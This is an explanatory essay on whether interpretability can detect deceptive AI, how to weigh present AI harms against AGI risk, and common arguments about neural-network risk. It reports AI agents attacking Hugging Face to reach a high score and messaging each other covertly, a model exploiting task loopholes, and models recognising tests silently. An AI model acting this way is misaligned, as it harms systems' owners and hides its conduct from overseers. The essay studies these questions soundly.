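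The other change is from models that answer questions to agents that act, and the evidence here is less encouraging. Nanda, Smith and their colleagues wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that matter now, which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning. They were also disappointed with progress in ambitious reverse-engineering, including their own. Scale is a clear difficulty, since a circuit graph explains one token and the agents that broke into Hugging Face took thousands of actions.

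Simple methods have transferred better. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the same change in research direction, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises that it is being tested. In that work, activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the network's activations while it runs, was more effective than complicated methods.

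Researchers can try probing and steering on any network that runs on a computer, whatever its design, because they can record and change its activations. However, both methods usually assume that the network stores a concept as a direction. Henry admits that his own toolkit depends on this regularity and that a superintelligent model might not have it. Researchers can detect when a probe stops working by testing it on labelled examples, but they won't have many labelled examples of a very capable model deceiving people.

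A new architecture could undo much interpretability work. Some transformers now route each input through a few "experts", and even this modest change has made interventions harder to interpret. With a new architecture, researchers would have to retrain every autoencoder and transcoder, as they do now for each new model, and the features these learn might not be interpretable.

Olah theorized that how easily people can interpret a model depends on its capability. The simplest models, such as a small linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are hard to understand because they lack room for proper concepts, but networks become clearer again as they improve, up to about human ability. Beyond that, he expected concepts to stay crisp but become increasingly alien, so people would need more and more effort to understand them. If he was right, interpretability will work up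 to AGI but perhaps not far past it.

The rising part of Olah's curve has held up in image networks. InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the older AlexNet, and Cammarata's retrained version was easier still. The falling part is harder to check. Ho recommends testing methods on scientific models, where results can be checked against nature. Goodfire has done this with Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and recovered species' places on the tree of life from its activations. This is impressive for methods developed largely on language models, but biologists already knew the tree. Testing Olah's prediction would require finding a concept that a network has and people lack.

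Potts and Ho both answer more general doubts by comparing interpretability to biology. Biologists are not deterred by imperfect measurements or by studying organisms they did not design, and neural networks are far more open to experiment. Ho adds that, by his best guess, fewer than 150 people worked on interpretability full time, so hardly anyone has tried yet. These are good reasons to expect more progress, but weaker reasons to expect it to transfer to AGI. Mice change little over decades, while a frontier model is out of date within a year. Superposition also held up researchers for years even though they had complete access to their language models.

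### What a clean scan would be worth

Nanda (2025) argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that even if today's tools transfer to new models, a scan that finds no sign of deception tells an auditor very little. He used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. That view is attractive because a sophisticated model can say whatever its makers want to hear, but faking its internal computation seems much harder. Amodei compares questioning a model about deception to asking someone whether he is a terrorist.

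Nanda now calls this an isolated demand for rigour, because people notice the deep flaws of behavioural tests but forget that interpretability has equally deep ones, even when a model isn't trying to hide anything. The tools make errors, researchers have no ground truth to check them against, and it is very hard to prove that something is absent. He asks whether someone would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before ruling out a deceptive circuit. Henry quotes a remark that interpretability may "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little".

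An alarm from a deception scan can be much stronger evidence than the absence of one. Suppose one model in ten is deceptive, and a scan catches 30% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If the scan raises an alarm, the chance that the model is deceptive rises from 10% to 77%. If it raises none, the chance falls only to 7.3%. To bring it below 1%, the scan would have to catch more than 91% of deceptive models, and nobody could measure that rate without deceptive models that resemble the ones it is meant to catch.

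In a 2025 discussion beneath Nanda's essay, one reader suggested that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another reader agreed in principle but replied that existing explanations account for about 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they cover. Goodfire's later work reports better figures, but for descriptions of single neurons, not whole behaviours.

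Another limit, which Hubinger points out in a passage that Segerie quotes, is that a dangerous model may not be thinking about deception at the time of the scan. A factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle, and a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may have no plan for doing so, but it could still take the opportunity when it came. The same limit applies to catching a model as it acquires a dangerous skill, because a capable model can assemble a new plan from knowledge that looked harmless.

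### Whether they will mature in time

In April 2025 Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or by some point between 2030 and 2035. In the same essay he wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He acknowledges the conflict and describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. The table compares his interpretability estimate with his own AI forecast and others.

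| Forecast of AGI or something close to it | Date | If interpretability matures in 2030 | If it matures in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, early case | 2026–2027 | 3–4 years late | 8–9 years late |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | 2028–2029 | 1–2 years late | 6–7 years late |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, one-in-four chance | 2039 | 9 years early | 4 years early |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, median | 2050 | 20 years early | 15 years early |

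The comparison is rough, because the rows use different definitions of AGI and Amodei's date is the earliest he thought possible. Still, the methods mature in time if AGI arrives when the later forecasts predict, but too late on the forecasts of the people who make the argument most strongly. Supporters can't solve this problem by adopting the later dates, because a longer wait makes transfer less likely. A method that researchers perfect on today's transformers has to keep working through perhaps two decades of new designs before the experts' median date.

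Amodei proposes strict controls on the export of advanced chips, which he argues could give the United States and its allies a lead of one or two years over China. They could spend part of that lead making interpretability sounder before building the most powerful systems. Even on the favorable assumptions that such systems become possible at the end of 2027 and the leading countries wait a full two years, the delay would end a few months before his earliest date. The plan also requires competing companies to wait while they are ahead.

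Anthropic set itself the nearer goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. With 2027 four weeks away, its tools have detected specific problems, but Anthropic has not shown that they detect most problems.

Amodei's better reply is that the race isn't all or nothing, since every advance improves people's ability to diagnose models, even if the research is unfinished. This is true, but it replaces the premise that interpretability will mature in time with the weaker premise that it will be useful in time. The weaker premise supports funding the work, but the original was supposed to support relying on it.

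AI itself might close the gap. Nanda says he cannot reason well about "thousands of years of mech interp geniuses in a data center", which he thinks reasonably likely to exist before superintelligence does. If so, people would need to trust these AI systems before trusting their findings. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that if people get the early stages right, they can be fairly confident that one system is not sabotaging them, and use it to become more confident in the next. "Or maybe not", he added. Interpretability would matter a great deal in that process, mainly for checking systems only slightly more advanced than today's.

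### Segerie's case against the benefits

Nanda listed 20 ways interpretability might reduce the risk from AI. Segerie rejected most of them. His general objection is that whatever someone wants to achieve with interpretability, there is probably a better way to achieve it without interpretability.

One hope is that interpretability will help predict future systems. Segerie objects that researchers usually discover a phenomenon from behaviour and explain it afterwards, as with grokking. He is right about the order, but an explanation, once found, can reveal progress that isn't visible in behaviour, as it did for Nanda's addition network. However, it did not let Nanda's team predict the jump in performance, and the argument that interpretability helps with AGI depends on that kind of forecast.

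Segerie's criticism of the plan to list every feature in a model and look for dangerous ones is more persuasive. A feature is not good or bad in itself. One that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at detecting dangerous guns. The abilities people fear, such as hacking, belong to the whole model and are built from harmless parts. Removing those parts would make the model worse at other tasks too.

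On deception, Segerie used Hubinger's eight levels of transparency, of which only the top two would help against a deceptive model. The field had reached level two. He wrote that if DeepMind announced it had caught a GPT deceiving people, it would most likely have discovered the deception through ordinary prompting.

Later evidence has weakened this part the most. In 2025 OpenAI researchers examined a version of GPT-4o that had learned to exploit loopholes in its tasks. Their main behavioural test found no misalignment, but a sparse autoencoder showed that a feature they associated with toxic characters was more active than in the ordinary model. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised tests without saying so. In both cases the model's internals revealed something that its behaviour did not, though neither model is a deceptive superintelligence.

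The case for Segerie's preferred alternative has also weakened. He wanted developers to keep models reasoning in plain English, and put the chance that the first dangerous models would need to do so at about 60%. Fabien Roger, who had proposed the idea, put it at 20%. Anthropic's interpretability team noted in December 2026 that the newest models write out less of their reasoning. One of Nanda's readers, who works on ways to control AI that might be hostile, had thought it reasonably likely that the models most in need of control would reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people cannot read. This would make it more important to look inside models, and probably harder.

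Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to Segerie's whole approach in a comment on the essay. He argued that breakthroughs open up possibilities nobody can imagine beforehand, and that it would have been hard to justify research on electricity before anyone understood it. Segerie answered that this argument would justify any research at all. He has a point, because it would also defend any of the rival agendas that interpretability researchers might switch to. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind gave a more specific defence, calling interpretability a bet on creating new abilities that later safety techniques could build on. Hubinger protested that Segerie had quoted his doubts about detecting deception through interpretability but left out his view that the other methods were even harder.

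Segerie's complaint that too many people work on interpretability met less resistance. At one training programme in June 2023, 14 of 16 final projects were on interpretability, and weekend research contests on the topic attracted about three times as many participants as contests on other topics. Ngo agreed that junior researchers were probably overdoing it, though other readers said that few topics suit beginners so well. Segerie also feared that interpretability work reassures people without making them safe, and helps companies look responsible while they race to develop AI. That fear has some force, because a scan that finds nothing does not show that a model is safe, and a company under pressure to release the model has a strong incentive to treat the result as good news.

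He later wrote that some of his claims had become incorrect, and that sparse autoencoders in particular had made him more hopeful. DeepMind's discouraging results with autoencoders weakened that reason for hope. He has not withdrawn his view that coordination between companies and governments matters more than interpretability. He argues that enough coordination could prevent the catastrophe by itself, whereas no amount of interpretability could.

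### Whether it speeds up capabilities

Knowing how a network works can help people build a stronger one. Segerie thinks they will usually use the knowledge this way before they use it for safety, because developers have clear measures of performance but not of safety. He gives the example of the induction head, a mechanism in transformers that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Researchers who understood it went on to design better architectures. He also cites a technique much like the logit lens, which reads a network's provisional answer at a middle layer. Engineers used it to make models answer faster, not to monitor them for deception.

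Some critics say that interpretability has never improved a model. In reply, Potts cites induction heads and a 2013 method for visualising networks that helped its inventors find the best image classifier at the time. Supporters who use these examples to show that the field is useful must also accept that it makes AI more capable.

In 2019, Olah accepted that his work probably sped up AI progress, but he bet that the benefits would outweigh this. He reasoned that if understanding networks is a better way to design them than trial and error, AI will advance faster but engineers will know what they are building. If trial and error keeps working better, he thought, interpretability will not speed up AI, and auditing will still be worthwhile. He had seen trial and error work better before. His team noticed that InceptionV1's detectors for three-dimensional curves all form in one place and wondered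 whether adding neurons there would help, but someone else got much better results by adding layers at random and trying a dozen other changes.

The bet leaves out a middle case, which one of Hubinger's readers described at the time. Understanding today's models can help researchers narrow the search for better ones, which they still find by trial and error. Nobody yet understands the new, stronger models, so understanding stays a step behind. The effect may also grow as experiments on large models become too expensive for random tinkering. When Olah asked machine learning researchers what would make them care about interpretability, nearly all said they wanted help improving their models. By his account, the field will grow fastest when it starts to help capabilities.

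None of this shows that the harm has been large. The known examples are few, and most of the visible progress has other sources. Segerie's two complaints are also in tension, since a field that is useless in practice cannot be speeding AI up by much. Both can be true only if interpretability helps capabilities more than it helps safety. That is plausible for research into why one architecture learns better than another, but much less so for audits of finished models, from which developers mainly learn what went wrong.

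### The version that survives

Nanda no longer expects interpretability to give high reliability against superintelligence, and he doubts that any current line of research will. He still thinks its value for the powerful systems that come before superintelligence "would be enough to justify investment". Evidence from inside a model is useful alongside behavioural tests because the two tend to fail for different reasons. Interpretability would probably not have been his first choice even for those earlier systems, since he thought in 2025 that reading their written reasoning was easier. Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

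Potts reaches a similar conclusion. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would spend heavily on people and AIs trying to make it misbehave, and rely on those tests in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

The argument that interpretability work helps with both present harms and AGI risk holds only for methods that beat simpler ones at finding faults in models now in use, and that researchers test again on each new generation. These methods improve audits of current models, and they could reveal real warning signs in the last systems built before dangerous ones. Repeated testing lets researchers measure whether a technique from 2026 still works on newer models instead of assuming it does, at least until a model becomes good enough to fool the test.

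Complete reverse-engineering needs a different defence. Christiano's Alignment Research Center works on algorithms that would predict a network's behaviour from its weights. Henry reports that Christiano gives this project a 5% or 10% chance of succeeding in a game-changing way. Christiano still considers it probably the most promising work for its cost. That is a reasonable case for a long shot, but people who regard AGI as speculation have little reason to accept it, because it depends on believing that the danger is large.

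## Whether present harms or AGI should come first

Testing each new generation of models for faults helps with both present harms and AGI risk, but most work on AI helps mainly with one. Studying how welfare offices use scoring software, for example, reveals little about how AGI might escape control. Funders and governments therefore have to choose, and each side has an argument for putting its own problem first.

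### The distraction argument

Critics of AGI talk argue roughly as follows.

1. Attention, money and regulators' time are limited.
2. Talk of AGI and extinction takes up a large share of them.
3. Without that talk, much of this share would go to present harms.
4. Present harms therefore go untreated because of it.

*Nature* made the argument in June 2023, a few weeks after the statement on extinction, in an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editorial compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand and said that "[f]earmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (Price, 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds two complaints in the editorial. The first is that doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other, which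 brings tech companies investment and weakens calls for regulation, and the second is that it lets a small circle of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute makes a more practical objection, that focusing on systems nobody has built yet "puts intervention way off on the horizon".

Müller and Spielkamp made a fuller case in a September 2025 AlgorithmWatch position paper, which they wrote with its lead author, Michele Loi. They take long-term risks seriously but object to making AGI the sole focus. They write that work on present accountability and long-term safety could in theory inform each other, but that this breaks down once one side multiplies a small probability of extinction by all future generations, because no present harm can outweigh the result. They also explain why companies might like to focus on AGI risk. If AI stays controllable,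 profits are safe, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter, so worrying about AGI costs a company nothing in the near term. Meanwhile, the company can cite its safety research as proof of responsibility.

Their evidence of influence includes $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety, and a fellowship through which it placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. This supports the claim that AGI takes up a large share of attention and money. It doesn't establish that present harms would otherwise have received that share, which would have to be true for AGI to be a distraction and not just a competing interest.

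Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while people were talking about extinction, but Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains both. They doubt that companies deliberately use extinction to avoid regulation, since frightened voters and politicians tend to want more of it. In 2024 California's governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. But California and New York now have reporting rules that cover only extreme incidents, which is much closer to what the critics feared. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development.

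### What extinction headlines do to readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether the argument holds for the public. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. One group saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential threats from AI. A second group saw headlines about immediate harms, a third saw headlines about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

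The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The table gives the average effect of the extinction headlines compared with seeing no headlines. An asterisk marks effects that stayed statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses at once.

| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
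|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the numbers in the last three rows should be negative, but five of the six are positive. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms, narrowly missed significance after correction (adjusted P = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger June experiment. The P value that Hoes and Gilardi report for June implies that the true effect among Americans was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. The June experiment had no British participants, so a real effect among them remains possible. In every group, people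 thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from this result that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which goes too far. Survey respondents can give every danger the top rating, but newspapers have limited space and regulators have limited staff. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of coverage. Hoes was more careful when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the finding is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and expertise.

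Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for campaigning or policy organisations, argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, even campaigners who care only about extinction have a reason to talk about present harms.

### Where money and research effort go

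The imbalance in philanthropy is large. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders of work on catastrophic AI risk. Its estimates total roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, though some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave $409 million in 2025 alone, more than the total that troubled Müller and Spielkamp, and expects to give about $1 billion in 2026.

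The nearest equivalent on the other side is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations concerned with AI's effects on work, education, democracy and the arts. It has committed $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The coalition announced its first pooled grants, a little over $18 million, in May 2026, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). On these figures, catastrophic risk gets about 18 times as much. The true ratio is smaller, because the comparison leaves out government research grants, university budgets and the ten foundations' separate giving.

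But the two lists have different donors, with different interests. Coefficient Giving, which grew partly out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, supports about a dozen causes, including AI safety. In August 2026 it made its largest grant yet to the Against Malaria Foundation. If its staff lost interest in AGI, it would be more likely to spend the money on mosquito nets than on audits of lending software. Krakovna said much the same in 2018, when far less money was involved.

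Donors also kept funding work on present harms after the risk of extinction from AI became news. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Foundations plan grants many months ahead, so the second grant rules out only a sudden collapse in funding.

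Academic effort looks far more evenly split between safety and ethics. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found 2,874 papers on safety alone, 2,959 on ethics alone and 609 on both. Many of the safety papers concern ordinary robustness, so research specifically about AGI must be much smaller than research on ethics, at least at conferences. Both fields together made up only about 6% of the papers, so it would be easier to recruit more researchers to work on biased software from the other 94% than from safety.

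Moving people between the two fields would be hard anyway. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Bálint Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to sort 3,536 papers by how they treat the other field, and checked a sample by hand. They classed 95.4% as not seriously engaging with it. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other side's concerns outright, but only 32 papers in total did so, and the dispute over distraction is more prominent in newspapers than in the research itself.

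The best evidence for the distraction argument comes from the companies' own publications. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five leading AI companies with six American universities, using 9,439 papers on generative AI published from January 2020 to March 2025. Company safety research concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and work on ethics and bias had become almost entirely academic. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. After adjusting for shared authorship, the study counted 8 company papers on misinformation and 53 academic ones. Neither group had published anything on users becoming addicted to chatbots or forming relationships with them, although families were already suing over these problems.

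Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial motives and ideas about existential risk, which place the danger in the model rather than in how people use it. They cannot separate the two causes with their data. A company has a legal reason not to publish research on the harm its product does, whatever its views on AGI, and aligning a model makes it easier to sell. Since universities devoted only 6% of their papers to the same areas, much of the neglect must have causes that aren't specific to companies. Still, a company's safety team has limited staff and chooses its own topics, so a trade-off is more believable here than among donors or newspaper readers.

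### The early-start argument

People who worry about AGI argue for priority in a different way.

1. AGI could do harm that nobody can reverse.
2. Defences against it take years to develop.
3. Conclusive proof of the danger may arrive only with the harm.
4. Work on the defences therefore has to begin before there is proof.

Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, defends the general principle that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms investigate many harmless chest pains because missing a heart attack is so dangerous. Criminal courts instead let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. In Price's view, the burden of proof on AGI should likewise fall on those who want to dismiss the danger, and he thinks Nature's editors could not have had the expertise to meet it.

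Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals had warned six months before the launch that the seals could fail and kill the crew. The night before, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours against launching, and managers overruled them. NASA's management had put the risk of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. As a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI, Price suggests the rate in commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

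The principle helps people decide when to take a risk seriously, but not how much to spend on it. A hospital can investigate every chest pain without closing its other wards. The early-start argument justifies an early start only for work that cannot wait. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Müller and Spielkamp quote, write that "some solutions need to be started well in advance", but they also accept that in many cases it makes sense to align a superintelligent AI and then leave the remaining problems to it.

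Some critics deny that proof will come too late. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks the dangers will not be sudden and people will have time to change course, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023). Swoboda and colleagues examine a more detailed version of this argument, in which humanity passes several checkpoints before a superintelligence could threaten it. People could decline to build one, keep control of the energy and chips it needs, keep it away from weapons, or turn it off. They have little confidence in the checkpoints that come after it exists, since a system far better than people at planning and persuasion would probably find ways around them. The earlier ones are more promising, but people can use them only if they can recognise a dangerous system before finishing it, which takes preparation.

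Recent evidence supports both sides. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a visible warning long before any catastrophe, as Brooks would predict, but Hugging Face did not know at first who was responsible. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a UK House of Lords committee judged fears of extinction exaggerated, yet could not rule out a rapid, uncontrollable spread of dangerous capabilities and noted the lack of early-warning indicators.

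*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) objects that global priorities should be urgent as well as important. It argues that if the people who signed the extinction statement believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should have shut down their data centres. This is a fair challenge to company leaders, but it does less damage to the case for prioritising extinction risk, because a danger ten years away still needs work now if the defence takes ten years to build.

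### What a year of research is worth

Both arguments are about how to use limited effort, so it helps to write down what one researcher-year is worth:

V = B + p × H × s × 0.9ᵀ

B is the work's present benefit, p is the probability of the later harm, H is the size of that harm, and s is the share of it that the work prevents if it still applies by then. T is the number of years until the harm. The last factor is the share of the work that is still relevant after T years. This share is assumed to fall by 10% a year as the technology changes, to 73% after 3 years, 35% after 10 and 12% after 20.

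The following numbers are invented for illustration, and benefits are measured in lives saved or the equivalent. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people, and a year of interpretability research on today's networks would prevent one ten-millionth of that risk. The later benefit is then 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 × 0.0000001 = 8 lives, before any reduction for the research becoming less relevant. Suppose the research also saves 2 lives now by exposing faults in current systems. The table compares it with testing medical software already in use and with theory that never goes out of date because it applies to any AI design.

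| One year of work | Present benefit | Later benefit if still relevant | Total, AGI in 3 years | Total, AGI in 10 years | Total, AGI in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing today's medical software | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Interpretability on today's networks | 2 | 8 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Theory for any AI design | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In this model, interpretability comes first if AGI is 3 years away and last if it is 20 years away. An AGI built in three years will probably resemble the networks researchers can study now. Even someone who gives present benefits no weight would choose interpretability over theory if AGI were less than about six and a half years away. Shorter timelines therefore give people worried about AGI more reason to work on the same networks as people worried about present harms.

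The convergence goes only one way. Someone who cares only about present harms would still choose the medical software, which saves 5 lives rather than 2, whatever the date of AGI. Two people may also study the same network for different faults, one looking for unfair refusals and the other for hidden goals.

The formula treats s as fixed, so it misses a drawback of short timelines. If the interpretability work needs five years before it prevents anything, it is worth only 2 when AGI is three years away, 6.7 when AGI is five years away, and less if it is further away. Work that produces results within months avoids this problem, which is one reason the labs have recently turned towards such projects. The 10% rate is also a guess, and the dispute over transfer is largely about this number. If relevance fell by 30% a year, only 34% would remain after three years, and if it fell by 2% a year,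 67% would remain after twenty.

### Where the formula fails

Researchers may be able to measure the present benefit, but they have to guess most of the other numbers. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.1% instead of 1%, the value of interpretability with AGI 3 years away falls from 7.8 to 2.6 and the value of theory falls from 4 to 0.4, so testing medical software comes first in all three columns. If the probability is 10%, medical software comes last in all three, with interpretability first if AGI is 3 years away and theory first if it is 10 or 20. Published estimates of this probability range at least from 0.1% to 10%, so the choice of estimate can put present harms first or last.

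Müller and Spielkamp consider this false precision because the probabilities are personal judgements. Price replies that the Challenger engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that risk managers routinely work with imprecise estimates because doing nothing is also a choice. He is right that judgement is unavoidable here. But an engineer can base an estimate for a seal on tests of that seal in the cold, whereas nobody has tested an AGI. A rough estimate can be good enough to justify some work on a danger but too imprecise to rank one project above another.

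Price also considers the worry, known as Pascal's mugging, that a large enough imagined disaster could justify anything, however unlikely the disaster is. He answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of p but not of s, the share of the risk that one more researcher removes, and nobody has any evidence about s. A tiny share is not absurd, since a thousand researchers who each removed one ten-millionth of the risk would together remove one ten-thousandth of it. But a share of one billionth would fit the evidence just as well, and it would reduce the 8 lives to 0.08.

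The size of the harm, H, raises a moral question that better data will not answer. Counting a trillion future people as well as the 8 billion now alive multiplies the later benefit by about 126, to roughly 1,000 lives. Even work that is 88% out of date then outweighs every present benefit in the table. Many people accept that future generations matter and still reject this result. Müller and Spielkamp also object to measuring all harm in a single unit, because they think a larger benefit elsewhere cannot cancel a violation of someone's basic rights. On this view, a lender owes an explanation to a borrower it refused, regardless of the calculation. Roytburg and Miller report that critics also call the usual outcome "deferred justice", because the people told to wait are disproportionately from groups that AI already harms.

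The formula also treats present and later harms as separate, which they may not be. If Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is right, some of the present benefit should also count in the later term. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests that systems well short of AGI could raise the risk of extinction from other sources. Müller and Spielkamp describe a path in which human rights violations weaken democracies, which then fail to cooperate against existential threats. They think this path is about as plausible as misaligned AI, but admit that the claim of a bias against such paths needs empirical research.

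Adding up separate researcher-years also misses the value of work that several later steps depend on. Suppose a defence against AGI needs three steps of four years each, in order, and AGI arrives in 12 years. A project started now finishes just in time, and one started a year late produces no working defence. The first year is therefore worth as much as the whole project, even if its findings are out of date by year five. Uncertainty lowers that value, because if each step has an even chance of success, all three succeed one time in eight.

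Early choices about institutions matter in the same way, because they constrain later ones. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give outside researchers graded access to the logs of deployed systems, with greater access for accredited auditors. Those who share the logs and those who investigate them would have legal protection. Researchers could use these logs both to measure bias and to spot early signs of catastrophic misuse. The arrangement would take years to negotiate, and neither use is possible until it exists.

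## What knowing how networks work tells you about risk

The ranking of the projects depended more on p, the probability of a catastrophe in the formula for a researcher-year, than on anything a researcher could measure. Many people think they can estimate p from what they know about neural networks. Four arguments of this kind start from something true or at least defensible, but each also needs premises about something other than networks to reach a conclusion about risk. One is that a network is only arithmetic, so it cannot want anything. Another is that nobody understands the arithmetic, so it must be dangerous. The other two are more careful and concern the limits of the current architecture and the behaviour that current training rewards.

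### "It only multiplies matrices"

1. A language model multiplies matrices (tables of numbers) to predict the next word.
2. Multiplying matrices and predicting words involve no goals.
3. So a language model has no goals, and cannot pursue one against its makers.

The first premise, that a model is trained to predict the next word, is nearly right for pre-training. But post-training rewards whole answers or finished tasks, so "predicts the next word" is a better description of how the finished model produces its output than of what its developers trained it to achieve.

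The second premise is wrong because a complete description of the parts can leave out what they do together. A chess program only switches transistors on and off, but in doing so it defends its king, and you can predict its next move much better by thinking about the king than about the transistors. Nanda's addition network only multiplied and added, but together those operations amounted to rotating five clock hands. If the argument worked, it would also apply to people, since brain cells only exchange chemicals and electrical pulses.

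None of this shows that any particular network has a goal. Showing that takes a test, which need not involve feelings. For estimating risk, a system pursues a goal if it keeps reaching the same result by other routes when something blocks the usual one. Clark's *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley* asks whether software can pursue an objective without wanting anything, as a heat-seeking missile does. It also explains instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any capable system with a goal will adopt the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Adopting these aims requires competence, but not desire or consciousness.

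By this test, OpenAI's agents had a goal on the weekend they attacked Hugging Face, because they found another way to a high score when the intended one was too hard. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an article in Breakthrough Journal, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. That may be right, but the article also points out that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous, let alone self-aware. Doubting that a network "really" wants things is therefore a poor reason to feel reassured.

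The low-level facts are still useful for deciding what to monitor. A finished model computes nothing between requests, so an aim that lasts for days must either come afresh from the fixed weights each time or persist outside them, in files, logs or messages to other copies. The agents in July used message boards to communicate covertly, according to the same article.

### "Nobody understands these systems"

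1. Nobody understands how neural networks produce their outputs.
2. Things that nobody understands are dangerous.
3. So neural networks are dangerous.

The first premise is true of mechanism in large models but much less true of the other kinds of understanding. The second is false as a general rule. Most of the counterexamples in this table come from readers' replies to *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*.

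| | Mostly safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism poorly understood | Plant varieties from ordinary breeding | Viruses altered in a laboratory to spread more easily |
| Mechanism well understood | Bridges | Computer viruses |

We can be confident that a danger has limits if we understand the mechanism behind it, but a long record or a natural barrier can also be enough. Farmers have bred plants for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was, and that record rules out many dangers. A drug with an unknown mechanism can harm only the people who take it. One reader argued that a new variety of wheat will not resist attempts to control it, which may not be true of an AI smarter than people. Advanced AI has neither a long record nor a natural barrier.

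The post's own claim was narrower and better. It was that much of the public's calm depends on a false belief that somebody wrote and understands every function of ChatGPT, so learning the truth should make people more worried. How much more depends on what they believed before. Someone who thinks the chance of a disaster is 0.5% if engineers understand the system and 5% if they do not, and who is 90% sure that they do, has an overall estimate of 0.95%. When she learns that they do not, her estimate rises to 5%. An engineer with the same two conditional estimates who knew this all along was already at 5% and has no reason to change. This is one reason the fact can reasonably alarm newcomers and bore specialists.

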